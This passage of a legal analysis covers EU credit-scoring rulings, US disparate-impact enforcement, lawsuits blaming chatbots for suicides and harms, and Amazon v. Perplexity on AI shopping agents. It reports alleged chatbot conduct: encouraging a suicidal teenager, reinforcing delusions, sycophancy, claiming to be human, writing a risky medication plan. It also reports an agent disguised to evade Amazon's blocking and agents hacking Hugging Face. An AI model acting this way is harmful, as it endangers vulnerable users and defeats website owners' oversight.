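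SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay loans. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. Like Workday, it argued that it only supplied information and that its customer made the decision.

The EU Court of Justice held on 7 December 2023 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the lender would not know how the score worked and SCHUFA, the German credit agency that did, would not have to explain it. Judge Rita Lin used a similar argument against Workday seven months later, but with different legal consequences. Under the European ruling, a credit agency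 needs one of the permitted grounds for automated decisions and must provide safeguards. The ruling doesn't make a score discriminatory, and it may not apply where a bank employee genuinely weighs the score against other evidence.

On 27 February 2025, the court explained what people can learn about such decisions. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that the customer could not be relied on to pay. The judges held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how their personal data had produced the result. Handing over an algorithm would not be enough, but it might be enough to say how different data would have changed the outcome, for instance that a higher income would have led to approval.

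Dun & Bradstreet could not refuse simply by calling its method a trade secret. It must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. Both judgments bind courts throughout the EU on the meaning of the GDPR, so they carry far more legal weight than any ruling so far in *Mobley*.

### The federal retreat since April 2025

The EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley in 2024, as the law firm Seyfarth notes in *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). It is unlikely to do so again, because on 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate impact law as far as possible. That September, the EEOC told its staff to close complaints that relied only on disparate impact. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from the lending rules, and in December the Justice Department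 repealed regulations that had applied it to organisations receiving federal money.

An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers and applicants can still sue under Title VII. The Supreme Court has recognised disparate impact claims under the age discrimination statute (2005) and the Fair Housing Act (2015). The Court has never decided whether the credit statute allows them, so claims against lenders are less secure. *Mobley* has continued without federal help.

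But private claimants cannot fully replace the EEOC. The agency can demand an employer's records during an investigation, before anyone has sued, whereas Mobley's lawyers have spent years trying to obtain comparable data. Lawsuits that need statistical experts are also expensive, and someone who lost one job opportunity may have little to gain from suing.

States can fill part of the gap. Massachusetts announced the Earnest settlement less than three months after Trump's order. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, whether or not they intended it. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, expressly cover automated decision systems and treat companies that perform hiring functions for employers as their agents. The federal government may challenge some state laws, and the FTC's proposed statement on AI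 accuracy already targets Colorado's.

### Should unequal results be enough?

Trump's order presents disparate impact as a threat to equal treatment. On this view, if any large gap can lead to a lawsuit, a cautious employer will consider people's race in hiring in order to close the gap. The Supreme Court dealt with such a conflict in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because it feared a lawsuit over how few Black candidates would be promoted. The Court held that discarding the results was itself intentional discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit.

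Defenders of disparate impact reply that a gap in outcomes is only the first step in a case, since an employer can keep a practice if it has a good reason for it. They also argue that intent is often impossible to prove. This point is particularly strong for AI, because a model can learn to favour people who resemble current employees even if nobody at the vendor or the employer intended it. Without disparate impact, Mobley's federal claims would have ended in July 2024, even if the tools were later shown to be biased.

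Much depends on how a company responds when it finds a gap. Title VII forbids employers to adjust test scores by race or sex, so a vendor cannot add points for one group. It can remove or replace an input that disadvantages a group and predicts little, and apply the new model to everyone. The objection in Trump's order has less force against that remedy than against removing a good predictor, which makes the model less accurate. Earnest could have tried to prove in court that a college's default rate was too useful to give up, but it settled.

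## Can a chatbot be a defective product when its conversations harm the user?

Since 2024, families in the United States have sued over suicides, killings and severe delusions that they blame on long conversations with chatbots. The families rely mainly on product liability, the law that makes companies pay for injuries from dangerous goods. Judges developed it for things like cars and power tools, so these cases often begin with a dispute over whether a chatbot is a product.

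### Defects, warnings and causes

Suppose a company sells an electric heater that catches fire if it falls over. The flaw is a design defect because every heater of that model has it. American courts use two main tests for design defects. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary buyer would expect. Under the risk-benefit test, it is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. Claimants usually point to a safer alternative, such as a switch that cuts the power when the heater tips. In California, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

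A well-designed product can still be defective if the maker does not warn about a danger that users would not recognise. The claimant must show that a warning would have made a difference, so a failure-to-warn claim usually fails if the buyer never read the label or already knew the danger.

Causation is often the hardest element to prove after a suicide. Judges traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which broke the link between an earlier wrong and the death. Many now make exceptions, for instance if the defendant had custody of the person or a duty to guard against suicide. The family still has to show that the person would probably have lived if the product had been safer, which is hard because people who die by suicide have often had several serious problems at once.

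If a court decides that a chatbot is a service, or that the complaint is really about what the chatbot said, the family cannot rely on strict liability but can still sue for negligence. The family then needs evidence of what a careful developer would have done, which Mark Walters lacked in his defamation case against OpenAI.

### Mushrooms and flight charts

American courts have usually refused to treat words as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the physical book was a product but the information in it was not, partly because strict liability for ideas could deter authors from sharing them. The court said aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, were different because a pilot uses a chart as a tool, much like a compass.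 It added that software that fails to work as designed might be a product too.

A chatbot resembles both the book and the chart. It is software with age checks, memory and safety filters that a company designs, but its output is mostly text. Injured users therefore base their claims on the design, and developers respond that the claims are really about the chatbot's words.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

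Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14. For ten months he had used Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play characters, which was then rated for ages 12 and over. The facts in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025) come from Garcia's complaint. She alleged that he became dependent on the app within a few months, fell in love with a character from *Game of Thrones* and gave up basketball. His therapist did not know about the app. His parents took his phone away, but he found it five days later and told the character that he could "come home" to her. The chatbot encouraged him to do so, and he died shortly afterwards.

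The phrase "come home" is ambiguous, and a claim based on it alone would have been weak. Garcia also complained that the app did not verify ages, gave users no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had characters that imitated human hesitation and insisted they were real people.

Judge Anne Conway let nearly all of the claims proceed in May 2025. She held that the app was a product for claims arising from its defects rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app". In her view, the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

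Conway also accepted that the company owed Sewell a duty of care. Florida law normally doesn't require people to prevent the suicide of someone who isn't in their custody. But anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk must take precautions, and Garcia alleged that the company had known the risks when it released the app. The failure-to-warn claim survived because Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of its dangers. Conway dismissed only the claim that the defendants had intentionally caused Garcia severe distress.

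Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, called the line between design and content "illusory", because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. The criticism is fair for some of the alleged defects, such as a character's claim to be human, which is both a design choice and content. The criticism is less convincing for age checks or a reporting button, which a court can assess without reading conversations. Goldman also argued that the lack of age checks cannot be a defect, because the First Amendment bars governments from requiring them online. The Supreme Court weakened that argument a month later in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), which upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on websites with a large share of sexual material. The Court did not decide whether a state may require them for a general chatbot.

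### The First Amendment defence

Character Technologies, the company behind the app, argued that its users had a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's words. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. Speech has to express something, and she thought the company had compared chatbots to video games without explaining what made them alike. She drew on Justice Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which Barrett asked whether a human has made any expressive choice when a language model determines what to remove from a website.

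The ruling attracted strong criticism. Goldman thought it was plainly wrong to deny that strings of words are speech, although he accepted that a court could reasonably ask who the speaker was. He noted that the company had apparently avoided claiming to be the speaker, perhaps because doing so could hurt it in a defamation case. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticises the ruling. The free speech group FIRE asked the judge to let an appeals court consider the question early. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argues that first rulings on a new technology tend to shape later ones.

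Goldman is probably right that the output is speech in the ordinary sense, but that would not end a case like Garcia's. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court held that the First Amendment barred a suit against Ozzy Osbourne and his record company by the parents of a young man who had killed himself after listening to Osbourne's music. In 2019, Massachusetts's highest court upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had pressed her boyfriend to kill himself, and rejected her free speech defence. A chatbot that replies to one distressed person is closer to Carter than to Osbourne, whose songs were the same for every listener, except that no human chooses the chatbot's words. Complaints about missing age checks or warnings would also be harder to defeat on free speech grounds than complaints about what a character said.

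### Google's role and the settlement

Garcia also sued Google. Two Google engineers had built a language model called LaMDA, which Google declined to release in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. The engineers left and founded Character Technologies. Google later supplied the new company with computing services, and in 2024 it rehired the founders as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal.

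Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Conway held that it could still be liable as the maker of a component if it had substantially participated in building its technology into the app and this had made the app defective. She also let an aiding and abetting claim proceed, because Google's researchers had allegedly identified the dangers and it had tailored its services to the company's needs.

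The ruling is narrower than Goldman's concern that any developer that lets others build on its model could become strictly liable for their products. Conway said that merely using similar technology that Google had made public would not have been enough. But a developer that helps a customer adapt its model for a companion app would have reason to worry, since that looks much more like the participation Garcia alleged.

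On 7 January 2026, Google and Character Technologies agreed in principle to settle Garcia's case and others in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, according to Dawn. They did not disclose the terms, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case.

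No jury therefore decided whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's rulings on products, speech or Google.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed methods with him and offered to help write a note. In the amended complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.*, they bring design defect and failure-to-warn claims under both strict liability and negligence, so the case could continue even if a court decided that ChatGPT was not a product.

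OpenAI answered in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), it argued that ChatGPT had not caused the death and had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that Adam had told ChatGPT his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told reporters that OpenAI also blamed Adam for breaking its terms of use. According to ThePrint, Edelson replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

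Adam's history is a serious defence, since it suggests that he might have died even if he had never used ChatGPT. The 100 referrals are more ambiguous, because they show that a safeguard was working but also that the conversations continued after the system had repeatedly detected danger. The parents can argue that a safer design would have ended those conversations or alerted an adult. The argument about the terms of use looks weaker. In California, misuse generally defeats a product claim only if the company could not have foreseen it, and OpenAI would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a teenager talking to ChatGPT about suicide. A jury may still reduce damages for the user's share of the fault.

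After the lawsuit, OpenAI introduced parental controls and alerts for parents of teenagers in distress. Courts usually don't admit such later improvements as proof of fault, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. California's Supreme Court held in 1974 that this rule does not apply to strict liability claims, so the Raines could try to use the new controls to show that a safer design had been feasible. This is another reason it matters whether ChatGPT is a product.

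### The other private suits

In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven more suits in California. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reports that the claimants accuse OpenAI of releasing its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", or too ready to agree with users. This theory concerns the model's behavior across thousands of conversations, so OpenAI's test results and staff messages could matter as much as any one chat.

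On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy ordered the Raine case coordinated with others in Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The order covered twelve cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Coordination lets one judge manage the evidence and rule on shared legal questions, but each family must still prove what caused its own loss.

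Some claimants never used ChatGPT. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes two lawsuits, one for each estate, which allege that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions, including that his mother was spying on him. Product liability can protect bystanders, as when a defective car hits a pedestrian, but here a person's violent act came between the product and the victim. In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, ruled that the overlapping state case was not a reason to dismiss or pause the suit by Soelberg's estate. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), he was deciding whether both cases could continue, not whether OpenAI was liable.

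A woman who says her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to harass her has added a claim for negligent entrustment in Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026). The usual example of negligent entrustment is lending a car to someone known to be drunk. The claim does not require a defective product, but the claimant must show that the lender had reason to know the borrower was dangerous. In April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). This was a short emergency order to prevent possible harm, so it is weak evidence of who will win.

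In a case about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI told a federal court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The chat records are likely to be crucial, because a general question about guns gives far less warning than a stated plan.

More lawsuits followed in October 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), a litigation group, sued over the death of a 15-year-old, among other cases. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive. Their case resembles the mushroom book case more than Garcia's did, because the alleged danger lay in the information itself. They can still argue that a safer product would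 have refused to write a personal medication plan.

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have found, after hearing the evidence, that ChatGPT was defective or had caused a death. OpenAI may invoke Section 230, but it is unsettled how that law applies to AI-written text.

### Florida's lawsuit

State attorneys general can avoid some of these problems because they can bring a deception claim without proving why a particular person died. Kentucky brought the first state action against a chatbot company when it sued Character Technologies in 2026 over harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026).

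On 1 June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. In *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026), the Florida Attorney General accuses the company and Altman of advertising ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing that it could encourage self-harm or violence, foster dependence in teenagers and give false information. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. Its claims include deception, negligence, defective design, failure to warn and public nuisance.

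Florida's deception claim looks like its strongest. The state quotes OpenAI's statement that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", which is specific enough for a court to compare with the company's test results. A general promise that safety is central to OpenAI's mission may count only as puffery. The design claim is less precise than Garcia's. Florida suggests that OpenAI could have built ChatGPT "without the harm-causing features", which does not identify a specific safer design, and it counts human extinction among the product's risks. The state also proposes more safety testing but would need to explain what that testing would have changed.

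Florida seeks a permanent order barring misleading claims about safety and the collection of young children's data without notice and parental consent. It also seeks damages and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. Under Florida law, wilful violations include those the company should have known about. The state alleges that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT. If a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million.

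### Eight more states

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported that a group of state attorneys general was investigating OpenAI by mid-June. Eight states sued in October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia.

The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed without good grounds that ChatGPT was safe, especially for children. Bernard and Hendrix describe examples involving suicide, violence, delusions, dangerous medical advice, poor tax advice and, in some complaints, computer crimes by AI agents. The states also argue that OpenAI made its models flattering and humanlike to keep people talking, and that it misled parents by rating the app for ages 12 or 13 and over.

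The states want courts to make OpenAI change how ChatGPT works and better protect its users, and they seek civil penalties and damages. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values. An order about age checks or advertising would follow from the alleged deception. Because no customer has bought a model that doesn't exist yet, a restriction on research would be much harder to justify under a consumer protection statute.

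OpenAI replied that it had created "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system could be perfect, and that it wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules. It had introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). A judge may find that these protections make some of the requested orders no longer necessary. But the protections do not address the allegation that earlier advertisements were misleading, and the states can seek penalties for past violations.

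### The FTC's companion chatbot inquiry

The FTC began its own inquiry in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children, enforce age limits, inform parents and make money from users' attention. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

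The FTC does not appear to have published any findings from its inquiry as of early December 2026. Such studies can take years. The FTC sent similar orders to social media companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. Families cannot yet rely on the inquiry as evidence of a defect, but the FTC could learn from it whether companies knew of dangers they did not disclose.

### Europe's revised Product Liability Directive

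The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly makes software a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. Claimants sue under the national laws that implement the directive, and liability is strict.

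Claims based on what a chatbot says may still be difficult. In 2021, under the previous directive, the EU Court of Justice considered the case of a reader who suffered a severe skin reaction after a newspaper column said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The revised directive's introductory text also excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book, from product liability. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answers are information too. An injured user would reply that generating answers is what the software does, so a dangerous answer is a malfunction. The user's argument seems stronger when a chatbot's encouragement harms someone in a crisis, but courts have not yet decided the point.

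The directive covers death, physical injury, "medically recognised" psychological harm, and damage to property and personal data files. A user with a diagnosed psychosis could therefore claim compensation, but distress without a recognised condition would not be enough. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Judges must consider foreseeable misuse, the needs of the intended users and the product's ability to learn after release, so an app aimed at lonely teenagers would need stronger safeguards than one for accountants.

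Claimants also get help with evidence. Once they present a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant documents, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the company must then disprove it. These rules could help a family obtain tests of how a chatbot behaves in long conversations. They may help less in proving that the chatbot caused a suicide, because much of the uncertainty is about the person's life rather than the software.

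A developer also remains responsible for later changes. Under the 1985 rules, a company could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it first supplied the product. The new rules remove that defence for defects caused by updates, or by missing safety updates, while the product is under the company's control. A business that substantially modifies someone else's software outside the original maker's control becomes liable as a manufacturer, so a startup that turns a general model into a virtual partner could be liable for its defects. A substantial update can also count as a new release, so a chatbot launched in 2024 could come under the new rules if its developer replaces the model in 2027.

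Companies can't exclude this liability in their terms of service. But countries may let them avoid it by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under their control. This defence might work if a model behaved in a wholly unexpected way, but it would be hard to use for a chatbot that flatters distressed users, because researchers and developers have openly discussed that problem for years.

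## Who is acting when an AI agent uses someone else's website?

An AI agent often works on computers that belong to neither its user nor its developer, and the owner may not want it there. The Ninth Circuit was the first American appeals court to consider this situation, in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Amazon accused Perplexity, an AI startup, of breaking an anti-hacking law because Perplexity's software shopped on Amazon's website at customers' request. On 4 August 2026 the court ruled that Amazon would probably lose, because the customers were the ones using the website.

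### How the Comet assistant shops

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer, much like Google Chrome. Comet has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. The digital rights group EFF, which supported Perplexity in court, explained the technology in EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). Suppose a user asks the Assistant to buy batteries:

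1. The browser requests a page from Amazon's servers and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers with the user's request.
3. Perplexity's AI models choose the next action, such as clicking on a product, and Perplexity's servers send that instruction back.
4. The Assistant performs the action in the browser, which requests the next page from Amazon.

Only the browser exchanges data with Amazon. The user's password and the cookie that lets Amazon recognise a logged-in user both stay on the user's computer. Amazon therefore receives requests from a customer's computer, under that customer's login, although Perplexity's servers choose what to click.

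### Amazon's objection

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity released Comet anyway, and Amazon demanded by letter that it stop. The main dispute was over the user-agent string, a short label that a browser sends to a website to identify itself. Amazon wanted this label to show when the Assistant was active, which would have let Amazon block it. Perplexity refused. Amazon found another way to detect and block the Assistant, but alleges that Perplexity then disguised it.

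Amazon also had commercial reasons to object. On Eric Goldman's blog, the lawyer Kieran McCarthy points out in *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?* (2026) that Amazon makes money from advertisements and product placement, which matter less if an agent browses for the shopper. Amazon has its own shopping agent, "Buy for Me", which buys things from other retailers' websites, so it isn't against such agents in general.

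### The elements of a CFAA claim

Amazon sued on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. Congress passed the CFAA in 1986 to stop people breaking into computers. It is mainly a criminal law, but victims can also sue. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, a claimant like Amazon has to show that the defendant:

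- intentionally accessed a computer,
- did so without authorisation, or went beyond the access it was allowed,
- obtained information by doing so,
- obtained it from a "protected computer", which covers practically any computer on the internet, and
- caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

Whether someone accessed a website is a separate question from whether they were authorised to. Most earlier disputes were about authorisation, because everyone agreed on who had accessed the site.

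The Supreme Court interpreted "access" and "authorisation" in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database, which his department's policy forbade. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, even if not for that purpose. It described access as entering a computer system or part of one, and said authorisation depends on whether the "gates" are up or down. It did not decide whether only technical barriers, such as passwords, count as gates, or whether contracts and policies can too.

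### The March injunction

Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a Ninth Circuit case about a website that brought people's social media accounts together in one place. Power Ventures used its members' Facebook accounts, with their permission, to send messages advertising itself, and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit held that Power Ventures needed permission from Facebook as well as from the members.

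Chesney thought the same reasoning applied to Perplexity. Customers had given the Assistant permission to enter their accounts, but Amazon had not. Her order covered the password-protected parts of Amazon's site.

A company that wins a preliminary injunction usually has to post a bond to compensate the other side if the order turns out to be wrong. Perplexity asked for $1 billion, based on its market valuation. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* reports that Chesney refused because she had too little information to estimate what Perplexity would lose from this one restriction. She delayed the order for a week so that Perplexity could appeal. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), the Ninth Circuit then suspended the order during the appeal, so the ban never took effect.

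### Why the user was the one accessing Amazon

Three judges heard the appeal in June. One of them, Eric Tung, suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers, according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia. He added that much of the case depended on finding the proper analogy.

Judge Milan Smith, writing for the court, rejected that view. He first concluded that Perplexity's computers did not communicate directly with Amazon's, because every request to Amazon came from the user's browser.

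He then asked whether Perplexity was accessing Amazon indirectly, by using the Assistant as its tool. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and Smith read "whoever" to mean a person or company. The Assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it could not be the one accessing Amazon. Smith concluded that the user was accessing Amazon with the Assistant's help. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but that alone did not mean it had entered Amazon's servers.

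Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts interpret ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour. The rule applied to Amazon's civil claim because the same words define the crime. Smith reasoned that if Perplexity was hacking Amazon, customers who asked for its help might be guilty of conspiracy or aiding the crime, and that Congress was unlikely to have wanted that.

The argument from "whoever" rules out the Assistant, but it doesn't help a court choose between the user and Perplexity, since either could be a "person" using a tool. The lack of a direct connection doesn't settle the question by itself either. A criminal who secretly takes over someone's laptop and uses it to break into a bank's system has surely accessed the bank's computers, even if only the laptop connects to them. But the laptop's owner never asked for this, whereas Comet's users did ask the Assistant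 to shop. The ruling is easier to defend if it relies on the requests both coming from the user's computer and carrying out the user's wishes.

Smith expressly left open whether, on different facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant in such a way that Perplexity itself entered Amazon's servers.

### How the court treated *Power Ventures*

The three judges did not overrule *Power Ventures*. Smith observed that the court in that case had assumed without discussion that Power Ventures had accessed Facebook, and had mostly analysed authorisation. Power Ventures had also caused messages to be sent on Facebook directly, whereas Perplexity's instructions passed through the user's computer.

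He compared the Assistant with the browser extension from *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), which collected data that Meta had already sent to users' computers. A district judge had found that this passive collection did not count as accessing Meta's servers. The Assistant went further by clicking and buying things, so neither case matched exactly.

The court did not decide whether any access was authorised, because Amazon was unlikely to prove access in the first place. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the court also did not decide whether Amazon had lost $5,000. A company that itself accesses a website after the owner has told it to stop can therefore still lose under *Power Ventures*.

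### California's broader statute

California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act looked more promising for Amazon. It covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it. It defines "access" broadly, to include instructing a computer, causing input to it or communicating with it.

The Ninth Circuit accepted that this was broader than the federal law, but thought the question was still which person accessed the computer or caused the access. It again answered that the user did.

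This part of the ruling is less convincing. Perplexity's servers choose each click, and each click sends input to Amazon's computers, so Perplexity arguably causes that input together with the user. The statute's wording doesn't obviously limit responsibility to one of them. California's state courts could read the statute differently and side with a website owner.

### The refusal to rehear the case

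Amazon also had to show that it would suffer irreparable harm without the injunction. It argued that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price, which would make shopping on its site worse. The judges found this harm rather abstract and thought that customers who had chosen to use the Assistant would blame it. They also found little evidence that the Assistant created a security risk for Amazon. *Agentic AI*, by the law firm Bristows, asks whether the judges would have taken that risk more seriously if the hearing had come after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

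On 18 August Amazon asked a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges to reconsider. It argued that the ruling had "degraded website owners' ability" to set terms for AI agents, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. It also argued that the three judges had applied the wrong standard of review. An appeals court should overturn an injunction only if the trial judge abused her discretion. But a legal error counts as abuse, and the three judges thought Chesney had made one about "access".

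The appeals court rejected Amazon's request on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues in the district court.

The ruling's interpretation of "access" applies in federal trial courts across nine western states, but it rests on preliminary evidence, and Amazon may still find out more about how much control Perplexity has. The court also wrote that its opinion does not create "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) calls the ruling a better precedent than Chesney's order, but notes that it did not get rid of *Power Ventures*, which some had hoped it would.

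### Amazon's best arguments and the replies

Amazon's strongest argument was that Perplexity's servers play an active role. A user of an ordinary browser decides what to click, whereas a user of the Assistant supplies a goal and Perplexity's models decide how to reach it. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which fills in a shopper's address at checkout, but the comparison is poor because Safari doesn't choose what to buy. A better reply is that the Assistant went to Amazon only because a customer with a valid account sent it there.

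Amazon could also argue that an owner has the right to decide who comes in. A gym can refuse to let members lend their cards to friends, however honest the friends are. Orin Kerr, a legal scholar who specialises in computer crime, proposes a different rule for shared passwords in *AI Agents and the CFAA* (Reason, 2026). He argues that people who log in on an account holder's behalf share the account holder's permission. For example, he once gave his assistant the password to an email account so that she could collect his students' assignments. Under his rule, someone who buys a password for their own purposes has no such permission.

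Kerr's rule would protect the Assistant while it was shopping for the user. But the rule is hard to reconcile with *Power Ventures* when a website has expressly refused access. Kerr also asks whether a shop's login is a gate, since many shops use accounts to keep track of customers rather than to protect private information. Amazon has a good answer, because its accounts contain home addresses, payment details and past orders.

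The alleged disguise looked worst for Perplexity. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, argues that it still wasn't hacking. Amazon had not cancelled any customer's login and had objected only to the software the customer used. Wu considers this a term of service "dressed in code". A critic in IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* also sees it as a contract dispute. This is a good argument against treating Perplexity as a criminal, but it doesn't show that any disguise was harmless. A shop trying to detect fraud has good reason to want to know whether a person or a program is checking out.

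Finally, EFF warned that a win for Amazon could let websites ban password managers, screen readers for blind people and the automated tools that journalists use. It cited ProPublica reporters who used software that imitated an Amazon shopper and found that the company's rankings hid the best deals from many customers. A court could distinguish most of these tools from an agent that spends money, but it would have no reason to do so if the website owner's objection alone decided the case.

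### Agents on the developer's servers

Many agents, unlike Comet, run on a computer that the developer controls. When OpenAI launched its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, for example, it said that ChatGPT used "its own virtual computer". If such an agent buys the batteries, that computer sends the requests to Amazon, so the first step in Smith's reasoning would favour Amazon.

The developer could still argue that the user is the one accessing the site, from a rented computer instead of a laptop. If a court disagreed, it would have to decide whether the developer had authorisation. The developer would have a strong defence for pages that anyone can see without logging in. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that collecting data from public profiles was probably not access "without authorization", because viewing them required no login. *Power Ventures* suggests that the developer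 would lose if it kept accessing a customer's account after Amazon had told it to stop.

It would be odd if the same purchase were lawful when the agent ran on a laptop but a federal offence when it ran on a rented server. The customer and Amazon may not care where the software runs. Wu would therefore ask for whom the agent was acting. A developer would share its user's permission unless the website owner could show that the developer had used the visit for its own purposes. For example, if an agent sent to buy batteries also copied the prices of 1,000 other products for its developer's database, the user's permission would not protect the developer for the copying.

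Wu's test is fairer than one based on architecture, but it is harder to apply. Amazon can see which pages the agent opens but not what the user asked for. An agent that opens 1,000 pages might be building a database or looking carefully for a bargain, and Amazon might have to sue to find out which. A developer can satisfy the Ninth Circuit's test by routing an agent's requests through the user's computer, so the ruling gives developers a reason to do that even if it has no other benefit.

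### Agents working without the user

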